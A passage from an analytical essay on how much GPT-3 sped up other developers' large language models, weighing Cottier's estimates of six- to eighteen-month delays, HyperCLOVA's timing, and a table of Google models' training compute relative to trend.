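A six-month delay would have been modest. Without GPT-3, DeepMind would have finished training Gopher around June 2021 instead of December 2020, and the base model of LaMDA would have existed by February 2022 instead of August 2021. With an 18-month delay, the dates would be June 2022 and February 2023. These dates assume that GPT-3 changed only the speed of the work. If it also changed what Google wanted to build, as the differences between Meena and LaMDA suggest, Google might have finished a large model on time, but one quite unlike GPT-3.

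Cottier estimated that another developer would have discovered GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws within about six months, but he based this on the same guess, so it isn't independent support. He did have some evidence that nobody else was about to publish. The first comparable model to become public, HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, came a year after GPT-3. Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that a rival had shelved a similar model to avoid looking like an imitator, since such a team would probably have improved its model and published within six months.

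### Was OpenAI simply more willing to spend?

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 came early mostly because OpenAI was willing and able to pay for more computation. He thought OpenAI differed from other leading developers, "especially Google", in its willingness. Turc similarly thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but was unsure "whether it would have been a priority".

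Cottier's own readings of the chart complicate this. To show that language models often rise far above the trend, he gave three examples, and all of them came from Google:

| Model | Date | Training FLOP | Trend at the time | Times above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation LSTM by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le | September 2014 | 7.3 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 | 18 |
| Google's neural translation system | September 2016 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^19 | 345 |
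| Meena | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^22 | 11 |

Cottier set the 2016 system aside as too extreme to shape anyone's expectations. GPT-3 was about 14 times above the same trend line when it came out, not much further than Meena had been four months earlier.

So Google was willing to devote unusual amounts of computation to a language system for a particular use, such as translation or conversation, but it hadn't yet devoted that much to a general text predictor with no fixed task. Cottier is probably right about willingness if it means willingness to pay for a general model of that kind. OpenAI had been strengthening its case for one since GPT-1. The 11-month and six-month figures leave out most of that earlier influence because they take as given GPT-1, GPT-2 and the two years Google had already had to respond to them.
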